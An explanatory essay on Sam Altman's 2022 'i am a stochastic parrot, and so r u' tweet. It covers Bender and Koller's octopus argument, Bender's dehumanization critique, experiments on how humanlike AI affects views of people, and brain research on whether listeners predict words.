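# Sam Altman's "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" and the dispute over whether language models understand

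## The phrase "stochastic parrot" and Altman's tweet

Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" on 4 December 2022, four days after the company released its chatbot ChatGPT. He was applying to himself and his readers a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two co-authors had published in 2021 to describe language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean.

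Altman's nine-word tweet touches on three separate questions, which helps explain why people have read it so differently. The first is whether people produce speech by predicting words, which is a question for psychology and brain science. The second is whether language models understand anything they write, and answering the first question does not answer the second. The third is the moral question of how people ought to regard one another, whatever turns out to be true of brains or software.

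### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible continuation is. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define the term in roughly this way and trace the idea back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in 1949. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into her". A model might give these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

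| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| coffee | 0.55 |
| tea | 0.30 |
| bowl | 0.12 |
| shoe | 0.03 |

To write something, the program draws one word at random with those odds. If the four words are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, "coffee" covers 0 to 0.55 and "tea" covers 0.55 to 0.85. The program picks a random point on the line. If the point is 0.71, the word is "tea". On another run the point might be 0.98, and the word would be "shoe". The program adds the word to the sentence, feeds the longer text back in, gets a new set of probabilities and draws again. It repeats this step hundreds of times to write a long answer.

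The probabilities come from training. The model gets real text with the next word hidden, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the hidden word a little more probable. After many repetitions over a large part of the internet, the estimates become very good. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, explains that the units are often pieces of words, called tokens, but this doesn't affect the dispute.

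Older language models used only the last few words, usually five or fewer. Transformers, the design that ChatGPT uses, can use much longer passages, and their output can stay on topic for paragraphs.

The description of a prediction task doesn't show how much a system must learn to do it well. The New Atlantis describes an early case in which the researcher Alec Radford trained a model to predict the next character in a collection of reviews and found that it had learned to track whether a review was angry or happy. Radford had not designed it to do that, but mood helps in predicting what comes next. So "it predicts the next word" accurately describes the training task and the output, but doesn't explain how the model produces that output.

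### The octopus argument

Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, had argued in 2020 that training of this kind cannot produce understanding. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), makes the case with definitions and a story about an octopus.

The argument depends a good deal on how it defines form, meaning and understanding. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey or bring about, then meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I. It contains the pairs (e, i) where a speaker can use e to evoke i. Understanding means retrieving i, given e.

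Conventional meaning lies between the two and stays constant wherever people use an expression. Bender and Koller write it as a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s. A speaker with an intent i picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the occasion. The listener recovers s, then works out i from the situation and from guesses about the speaker's mind. Working out i can be hard, as when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" and the listener has to realize that this means tucking a hand inside the coat.

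In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is hyper-intelligent and very good at statistical patterns, but it has never seen the islands and knows no English at first. In time, O can predict very accurately how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

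O manages small talk, which mostly has to be coherent and friendly. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it has noticed what B tends to say when similar words come up, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. To give useful help, O would have to connect the words to actual sticks and an actual bear, which it cannot do.

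The argument underneath runs as follows:

1. Meaning pairs expressions with things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only the expressions.
3. No learner can work out the pairing from the expressions alone, however many it sees.
4. So a system with only that training cannot learn meaning, and cannot understand.

The argument depends on step 3, which critics have since attacked. Bender and Koller defend it with a simpler example. Suppose a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but is never shown what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to execute one. They admit that this test is ridiculous and unfair, but say that is their point, because the data never contained what the task needs. They also consider the objection that there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. They answer that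 people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorize infinitely many replies. That answer assumes that O can only memorize, which is close to what is in dispute.

They also typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and got the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" The reply is funny, but it is weak evidence for a claim about what is possible in principle, since a better model might give better advice.

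Bender and Koller grant some exceptions. Real Java code includes unit tests, short programs that state which output should follow from which input, and a learner able to recognize them would have a little more than form to learn from. The same is true of text paired with photographs. Their argument is therefore about what a system learns from, not about whether predicting words is compatible with understanding them. It would not apply even to a person whose brain did nothing but predict, because that person would have learned the words "bear" and "stick" in a world with bears, sticks and other people.

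### What the 2021 paper added

Bender, Gebru and colleagues briefly adopt the conclusion that language models have no access to meaning, because languages pair form with meaning and the training data is only form. They also cite evidence that high scores on tests of language understanding can come from giveaway cues in the test itself. One of the studies they rely on, by Niven and Kao (2019), examined BERT, a Google model that had done surprisingly well at judging arguments. When Niven and Kao added negated versions of the test items, so that single words no longer gave away the answer, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

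"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot." Just before this, the paper says that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

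To say that the program has no communicative intent is to say that it is not trying to tell anyone anything. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest that one way to tell real intent from mere steering of a program's style or topic is to ask whether the system, or the organization running it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

The denial of a world model is a different sort of claim because it concerns a model's internals. A world model is an internal representation of the situation a text is about, which the system uses to produce its output. The paper again infers its conclusion from the training data, which "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and reports no examination of a model's internals to support it. Researchers later tested this kind of claim by experiment.

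"Haphazardly" is the weakest word in the definition. The toy example draws at random from odds that are not themselves random, and a system that gives "shoe" a 3% chance is not haphazard in the everyday sense. The word may mean only that no purpose guides the whole process. The phrase "without any reference to meaning" summarizes the octopus argument and is as strong as step 3.

Bender and colleagues argue that readers supply the coherence they find in a model's fluent output, so fluency is not good evidence that the model understands. People reading a text form a partial picture of what its author believes and wants, and of what they share with the author. They do this even when there is no author. The paper reproduces an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Given a set of questions and answers about a Russian mercenary group, GPT-3 continued it with a confident biography of the group's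 leader that reads as if someone had researched him.

The habit of reading meaning into fluent text can do harm. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The man did mean something, but the software replaced it with a different, readable message. The warning against this habit is sound whatever one thinks of the octopus thought experiment. The case shows that fluency is poor evidence of understanding, though it gives no reason to think that understanding is absent.

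Most of the paper is about the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, and about training data that is too vast to document and overrepresents dominant viewpoints. According to *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile of Bender in New York magazine, Google first approved the paper and then told its employees to take their names off it. Gebru refused and lost her job in December 2020. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with her and signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost hers in February 2021. Both believe that Google was retaliating.

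### The tweet and its readings

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Altman announced it in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison calls "low key". Altman posted the parrot tweet on 4 December. The next day he announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users, in a tweet that the psychologist Gernsbacher includes in *ChatGPT In the News*, for her students. Altman gave no explanation in the parrot tweet, and Weil reports none.

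By then the phrase had been circulating for almost two years. Bender's web page *Stochastic Parrots*, which collects press coverage of the paper, begins with December 2020 reports on Gebru's departure from Google, months before the paper appeared at a conference. By November 2023 the list includes a New Yorker piece called "Is My Toddler a Stochastic Parrot?", whose title, like Altman's tweet, applies the phrase to a person.

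The American Dialect Society (2024) included a special category for AI in its vote on the words of 2023. "ChatGPT" led the first round by 111 votes to 106, but "stochastic parrot" won the runoff by 147 to 130. The phrase was also nominated for overall Word of the Year, but lost to "enshittification". The society defined it as a large language model that can generate plausible text "without having any understanding". Under that definition, Altman's sentence cannot be literally true of a person, and calling language models stochastic parrots assumes that they don't understand, which is the point in dispute.

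People have since used the phrase more loosely. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* lists it next to "spicy autocomplete" and calls the idea that AI systems merely parrot or predict words "highbrow misinformation". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell distinguishes AI systems from the models the phrase was coined for and says that the systems do not count as stochastic parrots. The distinction already mattered in December 2022, because Bender and Koller had defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further, on people's ratings of its answers.

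Altman quite possibly meant nothing much by the tweet. The lower case, the "r u" and the week in which it appeared all suggest that he was joking, cheerfully adopting the critics' insult. If so, there is no argument to assess. But the joke needs some thought behind it to be funny, and there are two candidates for what that thought was.

One objection is that people also rely on patterns and statistics when they use language, and they understand what they say, so the fact that something works by statistics cannot show that it lacks understanding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes this argument under the name of overgeneralization, without mentioning the tweet. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes a related argument that anyone determined to reduce a model to its lowest-level description could go further and say that it only crunches numbers and does not even predict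 words.

This is a respectable argument, but it only removes one reason for denying that models understand, without giving a reason to think they do. It also works only if "stochastic parrot" means "something that predicts words". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* distinguishes the two: a mere next-word predictor is a stochastic parrot only if predicting words rules out sensitivity to meaning. Bender and Koller based their case on the training data rather than on prediction itself, and language models plainly learn from different data than people do.

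The other, bleaker reading is that people understand no more than the models do and only flatter themselves that they mean things. This reading fits the 2021 definition badly. Altman had something to convey, if only a joke, and an audience he expected to get it, so he had the communicative intent that, under that definition, a language model's output lacks. Defending the bleak reading requires claiming that human intent is itself only the completion of patterns, and a tweet cannot establish that claim about brains. Still, Bender took the remark in much this way when she told Weil that people "devalue" themselves to match what a language model can do.

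## Bender's reply: the comparison devalues people

Bender's answer to Altman appeared in Weil's profile of 1 March 2023. Weil's larger subject is what happens when people stop noticing the difference between a person and a program that talks like one, and she treats the tweet as a sign that some already have. She writes that technology executives loved the phrase "stochastic parrot", though not in the way Bender intended. She describes Altman as so immersed in the tech world that he seemed to have lost perspective on anything outside it.

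Bender told Weil that the comparison turns up "ridiculously frequently". "People want to believe so badly that these language models are actually intelligent", Bender said, that they take their own minds as the point of reference and "devalue that to match what the language model can do". This is partly a claim about motive, and Weil gives no evidence for it. Some people who make the comparison have an argument for it, good or bad, and no obvious wish to believe the models are intelligent. Just before the quotation, Weil writes more bluntly that people are not parrots and do not just spit out words by probability. Those two sentences are easy to mistake for Bender's, but they are outside the quotation marks and in Weil's voice.

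Weil's own conclusions go much further. She predicts that a society unable to tell counterfeit people from real ones "will soon be no society at all", and she suspects that some of those behind the technology want to become a superspecies. The term "counterfeit people" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compares them to counterfeit money and wants the law to hold their makers strictly liable. His complaint is about deception, though, and Altman deceived nobody by calling himself a parrot. Judith Butler, the founding director of Berkeley's critical theory program, sees narcissism in the dream of proving that machines can do everything distinctively human, and do it better. Weil doesn't quote Dennett or Butler on the tweet.

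### Dehumanization and the computational metaphor

Bender had worked out the theory behind this answer before Altman tweeted. The slides for Bender's July 2022 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, given to cognitive scientists in Toronto, already include the question "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" The lecture became an article, Bender's *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (2024), which defines dehumanization as any of the following:

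1. a state of mind in which someone fails to see another person as fully human;
2. an act that expresses this state of mind, or that implies in some other way that another person is less than fully human;
3. the experience of being the target of such acts, or of acts that deny a person's human experience or rights.

"Fully human" means entitled to all human rights, equally in possession of an inner life and a point of view, and welcomed as one's full self. This definition is broad enough that even a cheerful remark, made without contempt, denies that someone is fully human if it implies that they have no inner life. Altman's "so r u" would do this if he meant "stochastic parrot" as the 2021 paper defined it and took that to rule out an inner life, but not if he meant only that people predict words.

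The form of dehumanization closest to the tweet is what the neuroscience critics Baria and Cross (2021) call the computational metaphor. It includes both the idea that the brain is a computer, which neuroscientists use and debate, and the idea that the computer is a brain, which technologists promote. Baria and Cross, whom Bender quotes, write that the metaphor credits computers with "more wisdom than is due" and makes human minds seem simpler than they are.

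The comparison devalues people by setting a standard that favors computers. People who compare minds with computers tend to pick out what the two seem to share, such as logic and calculation, and call that intelligence. This standard leaves out emotion, so emotion drops in rank, and so do people whom others regard as emotional. Baria and Cross argue that people have long used the same ranking to justify subjugating animals to humans, women to men and one race to another. On this account, the comparison harms some people much more than others.

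Bender also cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that talking about machines in human terms leads to talking about people in mechanical terms. He was criticizing writers on computer-assisted learning who seemed to think that Pavlov's dog captured the essence of mankind, when in his view it captured only a tiny fraction of what being a dog involves.

Bender's harshest criticism is of a comparison between language models and disabled people. In a 2021 blog post, Blaise Agüera y Arcas drew on the writings of Daniel Kish, who is blind, and Helen Keller, who was Deafblind, to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts, so language models might be forming them too. Bender objects that this dehumanizes blind and Deafblind people by likening them, specifically because of their disability, to something patently not human.

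The objection is partly fair. The argument uses Keller as a counterexample, which only works if she understood the world perfectly well, so it doesn't logically imply that she was less than human. But it singles out one group of people for comparison with software. It is also a weak analogy, since Keller had touch, a body and other people around her, and a model trained only on text has none of these. There is some evidence that people make such comparisons about particular groups. In interviews with makers of humanlike AI, *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) found that they often associated robots with behaviors autistic people prefer, such as communicating by text.

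The article's other five forms are digital physiognomy (claiming to read traits such as criminality from faces or voices), "ground lies" (treating carelessly collected data as a true picture of the world), irrelationality (treating knowledge as separate from human relationships), ghost work (hiding the workers who keep the systems running), and reinforcing the white racial frame.

Bender's February 2026 lecture, subtitled *The View from the Humanities*, keeps the definition, all six forms and the parrot question. In a new slide, Bender notes that people still make the disability argument and cites a comment published in *Nature* that month. The advice has changed more than the theory. Bender now urges humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research, and describes "AI" as a marketing term and an ideology as well as a set of products.

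### Likeness, worth and the axiom

Someone who likens people to language models may be taking a higher view of the models or a lower view of people. A person who thinks ChatGPT understands its own jokes thinks more of the model and no less of people. Altman's wording does suggest a lower view of people, because he applied to "i" and "u" a term that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines by the absence of meaning. But if he thought the term underrated the models, applying it to people as well doesn't devalue them.

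"Devalue" can also mean either to underrate what people can do or to respect them less. Bender's remark to Weil is about the first, since it refers to matching what a model "can do", while the theory of dehumanization is largely about the second. A person can do one without the other. For example, a teacher may badly underrate a pupil's abilities without doubting that the pupil has rights.

As Weil reports it, a man in the audience at the 2022 lecture wanted to separate "a human, the biological category" from a person worthy of moral respect. He said that some humans are awful and that he would be happy to be lumped in with his dog. Bender answered that anyone who is human is due "a certain moral respect" by virtue of being human, and that many present wrongs come from not according humanity to humans. The man replied that perhaps all humans do deserve such respect, but for some reason other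 than their species. Weil later describes him as having challenged the need to give all humans equal moral consideration, but that isn't quite what he said, since he was asking why humans deserve respect.

Both answers have problems. If respect rests on being human, infants and severely disabled people don't have to pass a test to get it, but it is unclear why species should matter so much, or what people owe the dog. If it rests on some capacity, such as the capacity to suffer, the dog is included, but it is unclear why people who have more or less of that capacity should all count equally. Bender gives the practical case for the first view but doesn't answer the man's question about its basis.

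Neither view makes respect depend on how the brain produces sentences. If neuroscientists showed that people choose each word by probability, a person with a broken leg would be in just as much pain and would have the same right to a doctor. This protects Bender's moral claim from anything psychologists might discover. It also weakens the complaint against Altman, because someone can believe that brains predict words without devaluing anybody. Believing that nobody has an inner life would threaten people's standing, but that is a much stranger belief.

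Bender refuses to take up the parrot question. In the 2024 article, she says she will not have conversations with people who won't "posit my humanity as a basic axiom", that is, accept it without proof. This seems a reasonable rule for conversation, because nobody can prove to a determined skeptic that they have an inner life, and it is humiliating to have to try before discussing software.

The axiom implies that Bender is not a stochastic parrot in the 2021 sense, but only by assuming that Bender has a point of view and something to convey. It can't establish how Bender's brain picks words. It also doesn't show that language models lack understanding, since granting an inner life to people doesn't deny one to anything else. Bender needs the octopus argument or something like it to show that.

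### Altman's energy comparison

Altman compared people with AI more seriously on 20 February 2026, in an onstage interview at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Asked about AI's electricity use, he called the concern fair and said the world must move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. He then said that people also need "a lot of energy to train", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*. He told the crowd, some of whom laughed, that a person has to live and eat for some 20 years to become smart, and that producing each person also took the evolution of the 100 billion humans who have ever lived.

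Altman argued that critics count the energy used to train a model but ignore the energy used to raise a person. He thought the fair comparison was between a trained model answering a question and an adult answering it, and that AI had probably already caught up in energy efficiency by that measure.

The reaction was largely hostile. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates, and Gizmodo describes a cold reception online. *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), an essay that Kritik Bakış republished, notes that Dario Amodei, chief executive of rival Anthropic, had made a similar analogy a week earlier.

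It is reasonable to compare the energy a person and a model each use to answer a question, but not to count the person's 20 years of food. People would eat that food whether or not anyone built a data center, so the electricity for AI is additional. By counting it, Altman also treats childhood as energy spent to produce someone who can answer questions, which is a clear case of the computational metaphor. Bender's charge fits this comparison better than it fits the tweet, because here Altman was defending AI's energy use.

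### Experiments on seeing machines as human

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) provides the closest evidence on whether such comparisons change how people treat each other. It reports five preregistered online experiments. Kim and McGill expected that people who see a humanlike mind in a machine would start to judge humans and machines as more alike. They expected this to lower people's ratings of humans, since people still rate machines well below humans. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

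| Study | Sample | What participants saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | A robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers (1–7): 3.04 against 2.64, d = 0.38 |
| 2 | 451 | The same videos, with or without a claim that the robot has X-ray and other superhuman vision | Dehumanization of people (1–7): 3.32 for dancing against 2.99, d = 0.32; with superhuman vision, 2.83 against 3.16, d = −0.37 |
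| 3 | 651 | An AI therapist, an AI diagnostician, or a program that summarizes surveys | Dehumanization (1–7): 3.12, 2.92 and 2.86; therapist against survey program, d = 0.21 |
| 4 | 280 | An article describing AI as emotionally gifted, or as emotionally limited | Humanness of an average person (0–100): 77.8 against 83.4, d = 0.27 |
| 5 | 331 | A virtual assistant that responds to customers' moods, or one that summarizes their details | Humanness of a human operator (0–100): 83.7 against 88.3, d = 0.23 |

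The last two studies also measured choices with real stakes. In Study 4, participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose which gift card they would receive if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotionally gifted AI, 65% chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% of the others. In Study 5, 37% gave a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff, compared with 50% in the other group.

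In these two studies, the likeness between people and AI raised ratings of AI more than it lowered ratings of people. In Study 4, the gap between them shrank by about 20 points on the 100-point scale, as the AI's rating rose by 14 points and the average person's fell by 6. In Study 5, the AI's rating rose by 10.5 points and the average person's fell by 4.6. Bender is therefore right that a likeness can lower how people are rated.

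The effects are small, and the drops in the ratings of people are barely statistically significant (p = 0.024 and 0.036). Study 4 had no neutral group, and its comparison group read an article stressing that AI can't really feel as people do, which may have raised their rating of people. Praise for AI might also make a technology company's gift card more attractive, whatever the reader thinks of warehouse workers. Study 3 did have a neutral group, and Study 5 avoided the gift card problem by measuring donations.

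Other researchers have found the opposite reaction. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an experiment by Santoro and Monin in which about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees. Those who read about AI then rated distinctively human attributes, such as personality and morality, as more essential to being human. The finding concerns people's concept of a human, however, and doesn't show that they would treat a warehouse worker any better.

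Later studies mostly address different questions. Dang and Liu's *Extended artificial intelligence aversion* (2024) found in eight preregistered studies with 2,317 people that participants denied humanness, especially emotional capacity, to those who turn to AI for advice. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Humanlike design made users see a chatbot as more human, but its effects on trust and engagement varied, and neither experiment measured how users saw other people. Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) improves on single-session studies by following 183 people over time, but it examines the effect on users' own social lives. In *Missing the human in AI* (2026), Monti, Grünloh and Worthington attribute the risk instead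 to chatbots that draw out emotion and attention they cannot return. They argue from one researcher's own experience and from philosophy and law, without an experiment.

These findings bear only loosely on Altman's tweet. Kim and McGill's participants saw or read about machines with apparent feelings, and none of them read a claim that people are like machines. In Study 3, an AI with impressive cognitive skills but no emotional ones had no detectable effect on how people saw others, and a remark about parrots and probability is more about cognition than emotion. Calling a model a stochastic parrot also attributes hardly any mind to it, so on Kim and McGill's account the phrase should do little to lower people's view of others. Their results give better support to Bender's warnings about chatbots that simulate feelings. It would be easy to test the tweet itself by showing it to half of a large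 sample and then asking everyone to place a stranger on the same 100-point scale.

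## Are people predictors of words?

The second half of Altman's tweet, "and so r u", is a claim about people. The better of the two arguments that may lie behind it has three steps:

1. Human speech fits the description "probabilistic prediction of words".
2. People understand what they say.
3. So a system can fit that description and still understand.

The conclusion follows, because one counterexample refutes the rule that no predictor of words can understand them. The argument doesn't show that language models understand, just as the existence of whales, which live in the sea and breathe air, doesn't show that herring breathe air. It also doesn't show that people are stochastic parrots in the full 2021 sense, because step 2 assumes that people understand what they say.

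Human speech fits the description in a weak sense, because nearly anything does. A program can assign a probability to every word of a wedding speech without showing how the speaker came up with it. The argument depends only on this weak sense. But "i am a stochastic parrot" suggests the stronger claim that people produce words by predicting them, which needs evidence from brains.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had been working on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a related objection in his talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024). He mocks a "religion of Justaism", whose followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot, and conclude that AI taking over from humanity is a science-fiction fantasy. When a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only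 seem to change civilization.

Aaronson argues that what AI will be able to do and whether it truly thinks are logically separate questions. He is right, but this means he is defending forecasts about AI's power, not the claim that models understand, since a system could transform the economy without understanding anything. The 2021 definition doesn't contain the word "just", so deleting it from "just a stochastic parrot" leaves the definition's claim about meaning unanswered.

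### Brain signals before a word

The best-known evidence that people predict words comes from *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022). The study began by having 50 people go through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast story, with ten words visible at a time, and type what they thought the next word would be. On average, 28% of them got a given word right, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. Mostly the same words were easy or hard for GPT-2 to predict (the correlation with human guesses was 0.79). Still, people missed nearly three quarters of the words, and failing to guess most of a story in advance doesn't stop anyone from understanding it.

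Guessing on request doesn't show that people predict when nobody asks them to. Goldstein and colleagues therefore played the same story to nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of their brains, 1,339 in all, and gave them no instruction to predict anything. The analysis went like this:

1. Turn each word into a list of 50 numbers, called an embedding. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists.
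2. For each electrode, and for each moment before and after the word begins, fit a formula that estimates the strength of the brain signal from those numbers.
3. Try the formula on words left out of the fitting, and correlate its estimates with the real recordings.

If the correlation is above chance before the listener hears a word, the signal is already related to that word. Across 160 electrodes in the left half of the brain, the correlation was above chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began and peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after it began. With embeddings from GPT-2, which also reflect the preceding text, the correlation was above chance as much as four seconds before the word began.

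Goldstein and colleagues also looked at words that GPT-2 had failed to predict. The listeners' brain signals matched GPT-2's wrong guess before such a word was spoken and the word itself afterwards. They conclude that the brain, like a language model, constantly predicts the next word, though they say the two process words by different internal mechanisms.

This result can occur even if the brain predicts nothing. In a Sherlock Holmes story, the word before "Holmes" is very often "Sherlock", so the embedding of "Holmes" contains information about what the listener was hearing half a second earlier. A formula can use that information to estimate the brain's response to "Sherlock", which makes it look as if "Holmes" appears in the brain before the listener hears it.

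Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues tested this in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* by running the same analysis on the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything. They first reproduced the early signals with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, in three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. Then they replaced the brain recordings with the sound's loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. The sound before a word was also related to the coming word, and more strongly when the word was predictable. They also found the early relation in the sound of Goldstein's podcast.

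Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They repeated their analysis without recurring word pairs, and again after removing the previous word's information from the embeddings, and found the early signals both times. But Schönmann and colleagues applied the same kinds of correction to the sound recordings and still found the effect, so passing these checks proves little.

A second set of recordings, from 27 people who heard computer-generated speech, strengthens the criticism. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain signals and the sound, as one would expect if the speech was producing the effect. The result on wrong guesses may also have this explanation, because GPT-2 bases its guesses on the words already spoken, so even wrong guesses carry information about those words.

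In a 2026 commentary in *Language Models*, Antonello calls this explanation the "mirage" and accepts that Schönmann and colleagues have shown it is possible. He points out that such studies find only correlations, and asks for experiments that test causes directly.

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) analyzed Goldstein's recordings and about ten hours of MEG. They removed the influence of the eight preceding words, and the early signal was still there. They then tested whether it was the same signal that the brain produces on hearing the word, and found that it mostly wasn't. A formula fitted to recordings from 300 milliseconds after a word began also worked before the word, but only for the last 400 milliseconds or so. Adding the next word to the analysis improved the match only once people had heard that word. Adding the previous word helped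 well after it had ended, so the brain seems to hold on to words it has heard.

Azizpour and colleagues conclude that the early signals do not come from the brain activating the next word in advance. This seems right for most of the signal, but the overlap just before the word could be real prediction. The brain might also represent an expected word differently from a heard one.

### What kind of prediction

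None of these critics denies that people predict. Schönmann and colleagues point to many studies in which reading times and brain responses follow even small differences in how predictable a word is. The usual measure is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the word in its context. In the milk example, "coffee" (p = 0.55) has a surprisal of 0.9 bits and "shoe" (p = 0.03) has 5.1 bits. Goldstein and colleagues found that brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word rose with the word's surprisal, calculated from GPT-2's probabilities.

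Because this response comes after the word, it might show only that "shoe" is hard to fit into a sentence about milk, not that the listener expected "coffee". Patrick Krauss and Achim Schilling led a study, described in Bernstein Network's *Language processing*, that also found a rise in brain activity before words, which they took as a sign of prediction. But a general rise may mean that the brain is getting ready for a word without showing which one.

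People also don't seem to predict every word equally well. Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025), in *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, report three MEG experiments on morphemes, the smallest units of meaning. The brain responded more strongly to a morpheme's surprisal, or how unexpected it was, when the morpheme was inside a phrase than when it came just after a phrase boundary. In "the old man crossed the road", for instance, people would predict "man" more sharply than "crossed". They confirmed the pattern in brain recordings of people listening to English stories.

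The Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt, announcing research on this idea, says that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine (ESI, 2026). It suggests that the brain saves effort by predicting within phrases, because working memory is limited. The institute's claim goes a bit far, since people who predict better inside phrases are still predicting. But the finding is evidence against the idea that listeners treat speech as a plain string of words.

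People may also use the meaning of words to make these predictions, as Zyryanov, Pierz and Oganian (2026) claim in the title of their conference poster, *Word meaning, not co-occurrence statistics, is essential for predictive language processing*. If they are right, people do the opposite of what the 2021 definition describes.

### Speaking and thinking

Almost all of this evidence comes from people listening, whereas a language model writes. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned pairs of people in free conversation and found that speaking and listening rely on highly overlapping representations in the brain, so the results on listening probably have some bearing on speech. The researchers also found that conversation involves processes that passive listening doesn't.

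Overlap doesn't show that speakers choose words by how likely they are. Suppose most customers in a café order coffee and one man asks for tea. He says "tea" because he wants tea, not because he happened to draw the less likely word. A defender of the tweet could reply that "tea" was very likely given everything in the man's brain, including what he wanted. That may be true, but then the prediction depends on his intention, and calling him a predictor no longer suggests that he has nothing to convey.

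People can also think without words. The MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko discussed this with Bender on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 144 Emily M. Bender and Ev Fedorenko*, 2022). Fedorenko once believed that language was at the core of complex reasoning, but evidence from brain imaging and from people with severe language problems convinced her that very complex reasoning can happen without it. Her lab has found that the brain's language network is distinct from the networks for other kinds of thinking.

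Fedorenko also compares this language network with language models and finds that both are good at predicting upcoming words. So she accepts something close to Altman's claim for one part of the brain but rejects it for the whole person. Her evidence shows that adults who lose language can still reason. But they had already spent years using language to learn about the world, so it doesn't show that they could have learned to reason so well without ever having it.

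On Brain Inspired, Bender described having a great idea on a walk, then sitting down to write it and discovering that she had only "the first, second and sixth parts". Writing helps her work out the rest. She is using language to extend a thought she had already begun, which is hard to describe as merely continuing a string of words.

### How children learn to talk

In July 2022, Bender argued about learning with Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford. They were on a five-person panel, *The Place of Linguistics and Symbolic Structures* (Bender, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2022), at a conference in Seattle. According to Weil, Bender said that children learn language in relationship with their caregivers, and Manning said that their learning is "self-supervised", like that of an LLM. Self-supervised learning needs no one to label the answers because the data already contain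 them. For a language model, the answer is the next word in the text, which is hidden while the model predicts it.

They then disagreed about communication. Bender described it as at least two people working together, with joint attention, to agree on what one of them meant. Manning acknowledged that people also communicate with their faces and things like head tilts, but called the added information "marginal".

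Both sides could be partly right about learning. A child might learn a lot by guessing what her father will say next, and still depend on him to look at the same dog and answer when she points. Babies begin to share attention with adults in the second half of their first year, and researchers consistently find that children whose caregivers respond to them more closely do better at language. This is only an association, but it fits Bender's view better than the idea that social interaction matters little.

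Children also learn from far less language than models do. Goldstein's podcast has 5,113 words in half an hour, or about 10,200 an hour. A child who heard speech at that rate for twelve hours a day would hear about 45 million words a year, far more than any real child hears. Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Structure in One Child’s Linguistic Experience*, say that developers typically train neural networks on "orders of magnitude more language input than children receive".

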